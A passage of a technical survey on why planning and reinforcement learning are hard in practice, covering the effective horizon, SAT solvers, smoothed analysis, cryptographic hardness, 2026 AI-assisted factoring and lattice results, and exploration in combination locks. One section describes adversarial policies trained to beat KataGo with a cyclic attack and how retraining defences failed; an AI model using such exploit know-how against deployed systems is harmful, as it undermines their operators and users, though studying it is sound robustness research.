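The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, a lookahead of k = 1 and m = 9 random episodes, H is 1 + log₃ 9 = 3. For a 50-step task, GORP needs 67,500 steps of experience.

For a combination lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon, because random play almost never reaches the reward. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is very short. It is equally short if the agent receives all its points at the end, since a correct first move still raises the average final score of random play by one point. An earlier measure, the effective planning window, counts only rewards within a fixed number of steps, so the delayed version wrongly appears to be a worst case.

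The table compares how well five theoretical bounds predicted the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. The correlations are between rankings of the MDPs by difficulty, and the typical error is the median factor by which the bound was too high or too low.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
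| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Number of states, with systematic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranked the MDPs by difficulty best. Its correlations with PPO's and DQN's results were about as high as the 0.77 correlation between the two algorithms' results, so it predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. The bound based on the number of states was closer in absolute terms, but it separated easy MDPs from hard ones poorly.

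The effective horizon also predicted whether PPO and DQN would succeed, with 86% accuracy for each. For PPO, this is a clear improvement over the best earlier bound, which reached 75%, and over always predicting success, which would be right 61% of the time. For DQN, the gain is negligible because two earlier bounds already reached 85%.

The correlations cover only the MDPs that an algorithm solved, and the games were shortened. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested seven full-length Atari games, but these are too large for exact tables, so they could only compare GORP's scores with those of PPO and DQN. GORP beat both in two games and at least one of them in three more.

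Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment, which is already enough to compute the best policy. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It also does not account for generalization, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states, which is a major reason for using neural networks.

A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu, Russell and Dragan, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2024), extends the theory to random environments, where a fixed list of actions is not enough and the learner needs a policy that responds to the state. Their algorithm, SQIRL, gathers experience by random play, trains a model to predict the rewards that follow each action, and improves those predictions with a few steps of value iteration. Its performance correlated strongly with that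 of PPO and DQN. The theory also covers neural networks, provided they predict accurately in situations like those in their training data.

The original definition of the effective horizon also allows a trained policy to replace random play. In 82 of the MDPs, Laidlaw and colleagues initialized PPO with policies learned from human play or from similar environments, and the effective horizon predicted how much this would help. A good starting policy reaches rewards that random play would miss, so the learner needs less lookahead, much as AlphaZero needs less with a better network.

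It is less clear how common short effective horizons are outside benchmarks. Game designers usually want players to see their score rise as they make progress, and this feedback makes it possible to tell good moves from bad ones using random play. A task that nobody designed to be learnable, such as finding a working drug, may give no such feedback until the end.

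## Typical instances, adversarial instances and average-case hardness

How often a planner meets a hard instance depends on who or what produces the instances. Game designers want players to make progress, while an opponent looks for positions that a program handles badly, and a cryptographer tries to create problems that nobody can solve.

### Satisfiability solvers on industrial problems

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) notes that modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. Many of these formulas come from checking chip designs or software for errors. Some planners use the same solvers. If actions have deterministic effects, a formula can encode the search for a plan of, say, 20 steps, and any satisfying assignment gives a working plan.

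Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. Suppose a formula contains (not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c). Setting a to true forces b and c to be true, which makes the third clause false. The solver then adds the clause (not a), which eliminates half of all assignments. It never tries a = true again, even if it had made many unrelated guesses before reaching the contradiction.

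Industrial formulas seem to have a structure that suits this method. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) treats a formula as a network of variables, with links between variables that share a clause. Most industrial formulas, unlike random ones, divide into communities of variables, with many links within each community and few between communities.

But communities can't be the whole explanation. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved that satisfiability is still NP-hard for formulas with strong community structure, because adding many small, unrelated groups of variables to a hard formula gives it that structure without making it any easier. They also found that random formulas can be hard for clause-learning solvers even when the generator builds in communities to imitate industrial problems.

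Researchers have tried for decades to find a better measure. Some measures come with a proof that formulas scoring well on them are easy. One is the size of a formula's smallest backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy. A known backdoor of 20 variables reduces a formula to about a million easy cases. Other measures, such as community structure, correlate with solvers' running times but give no guarantee. According to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, no measure proposed by 2021 had both a guarantee and a correlation for a large share of industrial formulas. The paper's measure, which is based on communities within communities, separates easy industrial formulas from hard random or artificial ones with very high accuracy.

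### The peak of difficulty in random formulas

A generator of random formulas builds each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability 1/2. The difficulty then depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables, which researchers can set directly. At low ratios, almost every formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one, while at high ratios almost every formula is unsatisfiable and the solver runs into contradictions early. The switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found in 1992 that solving time peaks near the same ratio.

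A short calculation shows why there is a threshold. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and rn clauses has an average of

2ⁿ · (7/8)^(rn)

solutions. For large n, this average is close to zero once r exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so almost no formula above that ratio has a solution. The actual threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up.

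Survey propagation, an algorithm that physicists introduced in 2002, can find solutions to random formulas near the peak, even with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2. But Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at a fixed ratio well above the threshold, almost every random formula requires an exponentially long proof that it has no solution in a logical system called resolution. A clause-learning solver in effect constructs such a proof, so it takes exponential time on typical instances as well as on the worst ones. This is average-case hardness, although only for one family of algorithms.

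### Classical planning domains

In classical planning, actions have deterministic effects, the agent knows the starting state, and yes/no variables describe each state. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps, according to 2025 course slides from the University of Basel. One source of difficulty is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs, for example, takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves.

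Malte Helmert analysed the domains from planning competitions in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006). A domain is a family of problems with the same rules, such as delivering parcels by truck. In many of these domains, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete. Helmert's proofs that a domain is easy also provide an algorithm that finds a plan.

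Rearranging stacks of blocks, a standard planning exercise, shows the difference. A robot can move every misplaced block to the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Each misplaced block has to move at least once, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because blocks can obstruct each other in cycles, and the robot has to choose which ones to set aside to break those cycles with the fewest extra moves.

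This domain is forgiving because the robot can undo any move and never runs out of table space. Sokoban, another competition domain, is much less forgiving because the player can push boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Planning gets even harder with variables that can hold any number, such as an amount of money. The Basel slides list plan existence as undecidable in most versions with such variables, which can act like the counters in the undecidability proof for POMDPs.

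Helmert's results are good evidence that people often pose planning problems that are easy to solve. They are weaker evidence about planning problems in general, since competition organizers have little reason to choose a domain that no entrant can solve.

### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite the exponential examples of Klee and Minty. It starts from the worst instance, adds a little random noise, and measures the average running time:

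smoothed cost = maxₓ E[ T(x + σg) ].

Here x is an instance, g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise, and T is the running time. When σ = 0, the measure is the ordinary worst case. As σ grows, the noise outweighs the original instance, and the measure approaches an average over random instances. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. The hard instances are therefore so isolated that real data, with its small measurement errors, would almost never match one.

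The same idea has been less successful for planning. Policy iteration is a standard algorithm for MDPs that repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to any actions that look better. In 2023, Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis constructed MDPs on which policy iteration takes more than polynomially many rounds for total or average reward, even after any sufficiently small change to the probabilities and rewards. This shows that noise does not always remove hard instances. The difficulty comes from the algorithm, since linear programming still solves these MDPs in polynomial time.

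Adding noise also makes more sense for numbers than for logical formulas. Changing a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves a robot with nearly the same task, but swapping one variable in a formula that describes a chip may make it describe a different, faulty chip. No accepted theory predicts which real instances of satisfiability or planning will be easy, so engineers usually find out by running a solver.

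### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An opponent can seek out the rare situations where a program fails. KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same type as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

The adversary combines a neural network with tree search, as KataGo does, but it trains against KataGo instead of itself. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary search assumes that the opponent plays well. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

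The adversary won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In its main strategy, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. More search does not reliably prevent this, since the adversary can win even when KataGo runs 10 million simulations per move. The weakness is not unique to KataGo, because one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

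KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training the adversary further. A new cyclic attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which ran 65,536 simulations per move. The paper also tested two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network, and newly trained adversaries beat both.

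The lower win rates suggest that the defence makes attacks harder to find. But as of May 2024, a superhuman program that had trained against known attacks still lost more than half its games to an opponent trained to beat it.

People easily find the right moves in these positions, so the positions are not hard in the sense of complexity theory. KataGo fails in them because its learned evaluation, though accurate on the kinds of positions that arose in training, is unreliable on others. Robson's theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it places no limit on how well a program can play on the ordinary board. The adversary needed a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against. A program's average performance is not a reliable guide to how it will do against opponents with that kind of access.

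### Cryptography and hardness by design

Each user of a cryptographic system generates a random key, so breaking the system must be hard for almost every key. NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances are hard, which is not enough. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not rule out that typical instances of every problem in NP are easy. A cryptographer also needs a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions, so that the legitimate user can read the message.

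The RSA system does this by choosing two large random primes and publishing their product. Multiplying them takes a fraction of a second, but recovering them from a product of 2,048 bits is far beyond any public method on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The evidence is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed.

This difficulty carries over to planning. For example, a safe could be built to open when a robot types in a prime factor of a number printed on its door. The rules are short, the robot observes everything, and the plan for a 2,048-bit number takes only about 300 key presses. If factoring such numbers is hard on average, every planner will fail on almost all such safes, however well it has been trained. (Theorists use another cryptographic problem, learning parities with noise, to make similar arguments about environments that an agent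 has to learn.) A real robot might do better by looking for a written copy of the code, just as many real attackers steal a key instead of breaking the cryptography.

### The factoring records of 2026

The best public method for factoring a large number N on an ordinary computer is the general number field sieve. Its running time is roughly

exp( 1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) ),

which grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but more slowly than an exponential. The table applies this formula to the recent records and to two common key sizes.

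| Length of N | Work relative to 829 bits | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | Factored in February 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | Factored on September 3, 2026 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 | Factored on September 19, 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | Not factored; found in older systems |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion | Not factored; in wide use |

The record stood at 829 bits for more than six years, then was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with the company's AI agent Devin, though early reports conflicted on whether he had used AI. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, estimated that the 862-bit number would take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit one, as Hall reported in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*,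 and the formula gives a similar figure. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit number with Claude, as he describes in *RSA-896* (2026).

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). If the formula held exactly, a 1,024-bit number would take 30 times as much work, or about 900 GPU-years, roughly a month on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate leaves out memory, which also becomes a problem for larger numbers. Ivezic reports that Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations with large GPU fleets. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper still (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

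Keys of 2,048 bits are still safe from these methods. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that breaking one would take about 35 billion times the work of the 896-bit record, which would be around a trillion GPU-years.

The September records came from better engineering, with no change in the complexity of factoring. A task can therefore move from impossible to feasible in practice without any change in the theorems about it, at least when it is only a few times larger than what people could already do.

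### Revised assumptions about lattices

A large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so standards bodies are replacing RSA with systems that should resist quantum attacks. The leading candidates rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one central problem, learning with errors, someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes random linear equations about them, each slightly wrong. For example, if the secret is a = 3 and b = 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, then 2a + 4b equals 9, but the published equation might give 10. School algebra would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but with errors and hundreds of unknowns, the best known general methods take exponential time.

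The evidence for average-case hardness in lattice cryptography is unusual because it rests on worst-case hardness. In 2005, Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst instances of certain other lattice problems. If those problems are hard in the worst case for quantum computers, then random instances of learning with errors, including those used as cryptographic keys, are hard too.

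The main US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use equations with extra algebraic structure for speed. A similar theorem covers a structured version of the problem, but it guarantees hardness only if the worst instances of problems on "ideal lattices" are hard. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks have damaged ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption.

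AI systems have begun to revise such assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduces the estimated work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, a factor of 67 million, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the next size up. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against the larger versions.

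On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that changes the growth rate itself, solving certain structured lattice problems in quasipolynomial time. For a fixed number of structured blocks, its running time is n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each block. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, vastly more than earlier attacks. The attack's advantage appears as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks.

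The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will threaten systems in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and standardizing a wider range of designs. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users to change nothing for now, though he thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standard keys. On December 3, the US standards agency said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards (NIST, 2026). Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other theorems strengthen the case that these lattices are secure.

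October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also changed a growth rate. OpenAI's algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). Like Anthropic's, it is no faster than brute force at practical sizes, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it also does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into satisfiability adds too many variables.

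These cases affect how much weight to give a hardness assumption that rests on failed attempts to find a fast algorithm. Theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis since 1999. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core of the hypothesis's refutation without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Decades without a known algorithm are weaker evidence of hardness if the search was limited by how many people could do it.

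Some of the newest evidence is secret. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Christopher Soghoian stresses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that these discoveries are separate from the published lattice papers. The government has not identified the affected systems, so outside researchers can't yet tell which hardness assumptions have weakened.

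## Exploration in unknown environments and the combination lock

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can find out what each action does only by acting. Once it knows, the best plan may be trivial to compute. By contrast, a robot that has to open a safe by typing in a prime factor knows the rules and lacks only computing power. The standard worst case for exploration is the combination lock, which gives reward only after one exact sequence of actions.

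### How many attempts a lock takes

The combination lock in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is a chain of states, each with two actions. One action leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. The only reward comes after the last correct action. If the chain has 100 steps, an agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it needs about 10³⁰ attempts on average.

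An agent that recognizes each state and remembers its failures needs at most 101 attempts. It repeats the actions it knows to be correct until it reaches a state it has not solved, and then guesses. If the guess is right, it moves on and guesses again. If the guess is wrong, the attempt ends, but the agent now knows that the other action is correct in that state, so it fails at most once in each of the 100 states. On average it fails 50 times, because half the guesses are right. With ten actions, each failure rules out one of the nine wrong actions in one state, so the agent needs at most 901 attempts, compared with about 10¹⁰⁰ for random guessing.

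The lock is therefore hard for undirected exploration, but not for all exploration. A common undirected method is ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that has earned the best rewards so far and occasionally takes a random one. In a lock, no action earns any reward until the first success, so until then ε-greedy is no better than guessing.

The tree-shaped lock that Kearns and colleagues used to show the limits of planning with a simulator is much harder than the standard combination lock, because every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so the agent can't reuse what it learns from a failure.

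### Optimism and exploration bonuses

In most environments actions have random effects, so a single failure doesn't prove that an action was wrong. The usual remedy is optimism: the agent assumes that anything it knows little about is as good as the evidence allows. Almost all algorithms with polynomial bounds on sample complexity use this principle, according to *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced an algorithm called UCBVI. It works like this:

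1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all attempts so far.
2. Add a bonus of c/√N to the reward for each action in each state, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there and c is a constant.
3. Run value iteration on the estimated MDP with these bonuses included.
4. Follow the resulting policy for one attempt, then start again.

With c = 1, an action has a bonus of 1 after one try and 0.1 after 100 tries. Value iteration passes the bonuses back to earlier states, so the agent will follow a long sequence of actions to reach a state it has rarely visited. An agent that explores at random almost never completes such a sequence.

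The bonuses are large enough that the predicted reward is almost certainly at least as high as the best possible reward. If the agent earns less than predicted, it must have passed through states where its bonuses were still large, and each visit shrinks them. The loss in any attempt is therefore at most roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way. An action that the agent tries n times contributes

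1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

With H steps, S states and A actions, there are HSA combinations of step, state and action. Over T attempts they share HT visits, and the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly. The total loss is then at most about

2c · √(HSA · HT) = 2cH · √(SAT).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt falls towards zero. A more refined bonus removes a factor of √H, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the result matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For 102 states, two actions, 100 steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, the average loss falls to 0.1 after about two million attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lock takes only 101 attempts because its actions have fixed effects and every mistake is visible immediately.

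### Locks that hide the agent's progress

The problem becomes exponentially hard again if the agent can't tell whether it is still on the right path. Liu and colleagues describe a POMDP lock with a good state and a bad state at each step. The correct action keeps the agent in the good state, and one mistake puts it in the bad state for the rest of the attempt. Both states produce the same observation until the last step, so the observability condition fails completely. Each failed attempt rules out only one complete action sequence, so any learner needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon.

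Unlike the formula games, the combination lock is hard only because the agent lacks information. Planning would take no effort if someone told the agent the sequence.

Occasional feedback makes the lock much easier to solve. Suppose a light shows, after every m steps, whether all the actions so far were correct. The agent can then solve the lock one m-step segment at a time. The table gives the most attempts it could need for a lock with 100 steps and two possible actions at each step.

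| When the agent learns whether it is on the right path | Attempts needed at most |
|---|---|
| After every step | 101 |
| After every 10 steps | 10,231 |
| After every 20 steps | 5.2 million |
| After every 50 steps | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Only at the end | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the gap between signals, but only in proportion to the number of segments. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if identifying a state takes m consecutive observations, some environments require about Aᵐ⁻¹ attempts.

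### Observations that never repeat

Counting visits also fails when the agent never sees the same thing twice. A robot's camera produces a slightly different image each time the robot enters a room, so every new image has a count of zero. Theorists model this as a block MDP, which has a small number of hidden states, each with its own large set of possible observations. Because these sets don't overlap, a rule called a decoder could identify the state from a single observation, but the agent doesn't know this rule.

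*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) explains why this can make a lock intractable. If every observation is new and, as far as the agent knows, could belong to any state, the agent can't tell when it made its mistake. It then learns no more from failures than it did in the POMDP lock, even though each observation fully determines the state.

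The agent can learn efficiently if it knows that the true decoder belongs to a small enough set Φ. The number of attempts it needs is polynomial in log |Φ|, the horizon and the numbers of actions and hidden states, and does not depend on the number of possible observations. The intractable locks allow so many decoders that even log |Φ| is exponential in the horizon.

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) tested exploration on a "diabolical combination lock" in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. The lock has 100 steps, with ten actions and three hidden states per step, two good and one bad. In a good state, one action leads at random to one of the next two good states, and the other nine lead to the bad state for the rest of the attempt. Falling into the bad state gives a reward of 0.1 half the time, which draws the agent away from the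 final reward of 1. The agent sees only a list of 128 noisy numbers. Memorizing a sequence of actions doesn't work, because the two good states usually require different actions.

Their algorithm, HOMER, learns a decoder for one step at a time. It follows a policy already learned for reaching the previous step, takes a random action, and records the observations before and after. It then trains a classifier to distinguish these real transitions from fake ones, in which the second observation comes from a different attempt. *HOMER* (2020), a blog post by one of the algorithm's creators, explains that the classifier's structure makes it sort observations into a few groups. These groups serve as estimated hidden states. HOMER learns a policy for reaching each group and moves on to the next step.

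The standard algorithms PPO and A2C failed on locks with more than three steps because they learned to collect the decoy reward instead. Adding a novelty bonus let them solve locks of up to 25 steps, but not 50 or 100. This bonus, random network distillation, rewards the agent for observations on which a trained network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. HOMER solved every length tested, up to 100 steps, within the limit of ten million attempts.

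*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song et al., 2022) presents BRIEE, an algorithm that solved the 100-step lock in fewer attempts than HOMER. BRIEE learns a decoder and gives bonuses of roughly c/√N, where N counts visits to the estimated hidden state instead of the raw observation. Unlike HOMER's guarantee, BRIEE's doesn't require that the agent can reach every hidden state with reasonable probability. BRIEE can also use helpful rewards along the way, while HOMER explores without using rewards.

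BRIEE's polynomial guarantee contains the factor H⁹A¹⁴Z⁸/ε⁴, where Z is the number of hidden states and ε is the allowed loss. With Z = 3 and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 10⁴⁰ for the 100-step lock, so the guarantee does not explain why a few million attempts were enough. The test's observations were also much easier to decode than camera images. They were a fixed rotation of a simple code plus noise, and both algorithms used linear decoders, which can undo a rotation.

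### Why exploration can be harder than prediction

HOMER and BRIEE both use a neural network or another predictor for the difficult part of the problem. Such predictors work well in practice, but Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that exploration can be infeasible even where prediction is feasible, assuming that a problem called learning parities with noise is hard.

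In this problem, the learner has to find a secret string of n bits. Each sample consists of a random string and one extra bit, which is 0 if the two strings share a 1 in an even number of positions and 1 otherwise. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, they share a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the bit is 0. Noise flips this bit with probability 1/2 − δ. Without noise, the learner could recover the secret from slightly more than n samples by solving linear equations. No fast method is known for the noisy problem, and the proof assumes that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

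A small example shows how this separates exploration from prediction. The hidden state is a random bit b, and the agent sees a noisy parity sample with b added to its last bit (all sums here are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0). The next hidden bit is b plus the agent's action, which is also 0 or 1. To reach hidden state 0 reliably, the agent must choose an action equal to b, so it has to work out b from what it sees. (Each observation also contains an encrypted copy of b, which makes the environment a block MDP.)

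- In the prediction task, someone gives the learner labels that reveal b, at least approximately. If a label is exact, subtracting it leaves an ordinary parity sample with noise 1/2 − δ.
- While exploring, the agent has no labels and can only compare the two observations from one attempt. Adding them, and correcting for its own action, cancels b but combines their noise. The result is a parity sample with noise 1/2 − 2δ².

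With δ = 0.01, the bit is right 51% of the time in the first case and 50.02% in the second. Detecting the first bias takes around 10,000 samples, and detecting the second takes around 25 million. If the hardness assumption is true, the gap in computing time can be far larger than the gap in samples.

In this two-step example, random actions already reach each hidden state half the time, so only reliable control is hard. The full theorem uses longer tasks in which random actions fail too. It concerns exploration without rewards, where the goal is a set of policies that together reach every reachable hidden state. For any constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which such exploration takes at least

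(H · A · S · log |Φ|)^C

times as long as the matching prediction task, where S is the number of hidden states. If the quantity in brackets is 1,000 and C = 3, exploration takes a billion times as long.

A good predictor is therefore not always enough, because an explorer has to generate its own training data and may have no useful labels for it. Golowich and colleagues also proved, under a different cryptographic assumption, that an agent that does receive rewards and can consult a predictor still needs exponential time in some block MDPs, unless the predictor's error is exponentially small. In these MDPs, any two fixed sequences of actions lead to the same mix of hidden states, so comparing their results gives the predictor nothing to learn from.

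Most natural environments don't use cryptography to hide their states, as these do. Golowich and colleagues list three cases where good prediction is enough: the agent already has data covering the whole environment, the task has a single step, or actions have deterministic effects on the hidden state. HOMER's classifier also differs from the predictors in these theorems because it classifies pairs of successive observations, while they label one observation at a time.

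### Starting from a model that already knows something

A language model that starts reinforcement learning is rarely in the position of an agent guessing at random. Its earlier training makes some answers much more likely than others. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the value of this head start by the coverage coefficient,

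C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, π* is the best policy, and the maximum is over all prompts and answers. C is roughly the number of answers the base model must generate to produce a good one by chance.

Suppose the answer is the one sequence that opens a 100-step lock, and the best policy almost always gives it. If the base model chooses between two actions at random, C is about 10³⁰. If it gets each step right with probability 0.9, it produces the whole sequence with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, and C is about 38,000. At 0.99 per step, C is less than 3. But C still grows with length, and for 1,000 steps at 0.9 each it is about 10⁴⁶.

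Foster and colleagues separate the number of rewards a learner needs from the amount of computation. They study a simple family of policies that adjusts the base model's probabilities using d known features of each answer. Clever exploration can then learn from a number of rewards that is polynomial in d, however poor the coverage. But the number of answers that the learner has to sample from the model is at least about

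min{ C, exp(R/β) },

where R is the largest reward and β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the base model. Good coverage is therefore necessary for fast learning in this setting, unless the penalty is strong enough to keep the best policy close to the base model anyway. It is also sufficient, since their algorithm SpannerSampling runs in time polynomial in C and needs few rewards.

Exploring one token at a time can be even more efficient. Under additional assumptions about the features, efficiency depends on the coverage of each token instead of the whole answer. In the lock where the model chooses the correct token with probability 0.9 at each step, the coverage per token is only about 1.1. This method relies on returning to a partly written answer and trying a different continuation, which is easy with text but often impossible in the physical world.

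### What resets can and cannot do

Simulators often let a learner start partway through a task. A learner that can start at any step of a lock can find the correct last action first, then the one before it, and so on back to the beginning. This takes about 100 short searches and works even when the observations never repeat, provided the starting points include enough good states. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), an algorithm from 2003, works this way.

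PSDP has a polynomial guarantee only if its list of candidate policies contains every improvement the algorithm might make to a policy already on the list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that resets are not enough if this strict condition is dropped altogether. In their example, some starting points are decoys that the agent could never reach from the real start. These decoys behave like good states but give the opposite reward, so every fixed sequence of actions has the same average reward.

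*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) settled the case in between, where the list contains the best policy but not necessarily the improvements. The number of attempts can still be exponential in the horizon. Li obtained the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro.

The proof adds a second lock that blocks the backward search. From the real beginning, only the first half of the actions matters. Resets into the first half sometimes put the learner on a separate track that gives a reward of 1 if all the remaining actions are correct. A mistake in the second half of this track reduces the reward to 0. The rewards are balanced so that every sequence with a mistake gives 1/2 or 0 equally often, wherever the mistake is. No reset starts the learner past the midpoint of this track, and even from there it must guess the whole second half correctly before it gets any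 useful signal.

A stricter condition rules out this trick by requiring the resets to cover every state that an action could lead to, even from states that the agent can't reach from the beginning. Li proved that under this condition, the number of samples needed is exponential only in √H. The matching algorithm learns √H steps at a time by trying random sequences of actions within each block. For 100 steps and two actions, each block of ten steps has 1,024 possible sequences, and errors can multiply across only the nine boundaries between blocks instead of the 99 between single steps.

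A simulator may also let the learner return to an exact state it has seen before. The table compares these kinds of access in environments where observations never repeat. "Polynomial" means a polynomial number of attempts is enough, given suitable coverage of the states, and "exponential" means the number of attempts needed is exponential in the worst case.

| Extra access | What the learner knows in advance | Attempts |
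|---|---|---|
| Return to states already seen | Policies, including all improvements | Exponential |
| Return to states already seen | Estimates of future reward, one of them correct | Polynomial |
| Resets that cover the environment | Policies, including all improvements | Polynomial |
| Resets that cover the environment | Policies, including the best one | Exponential in H, or in √H with stricter coverage |
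| Both | Any list of policies, in a block MDP | Polynomial |

The result in the first row holds even if the learner can query the simulator on any observation, including ones it has never seen. In the hard example, a bad state has 2ᴴ times as many possible observations as a good one, so a randomly chosen observation almost certainly belongs to a bad state.

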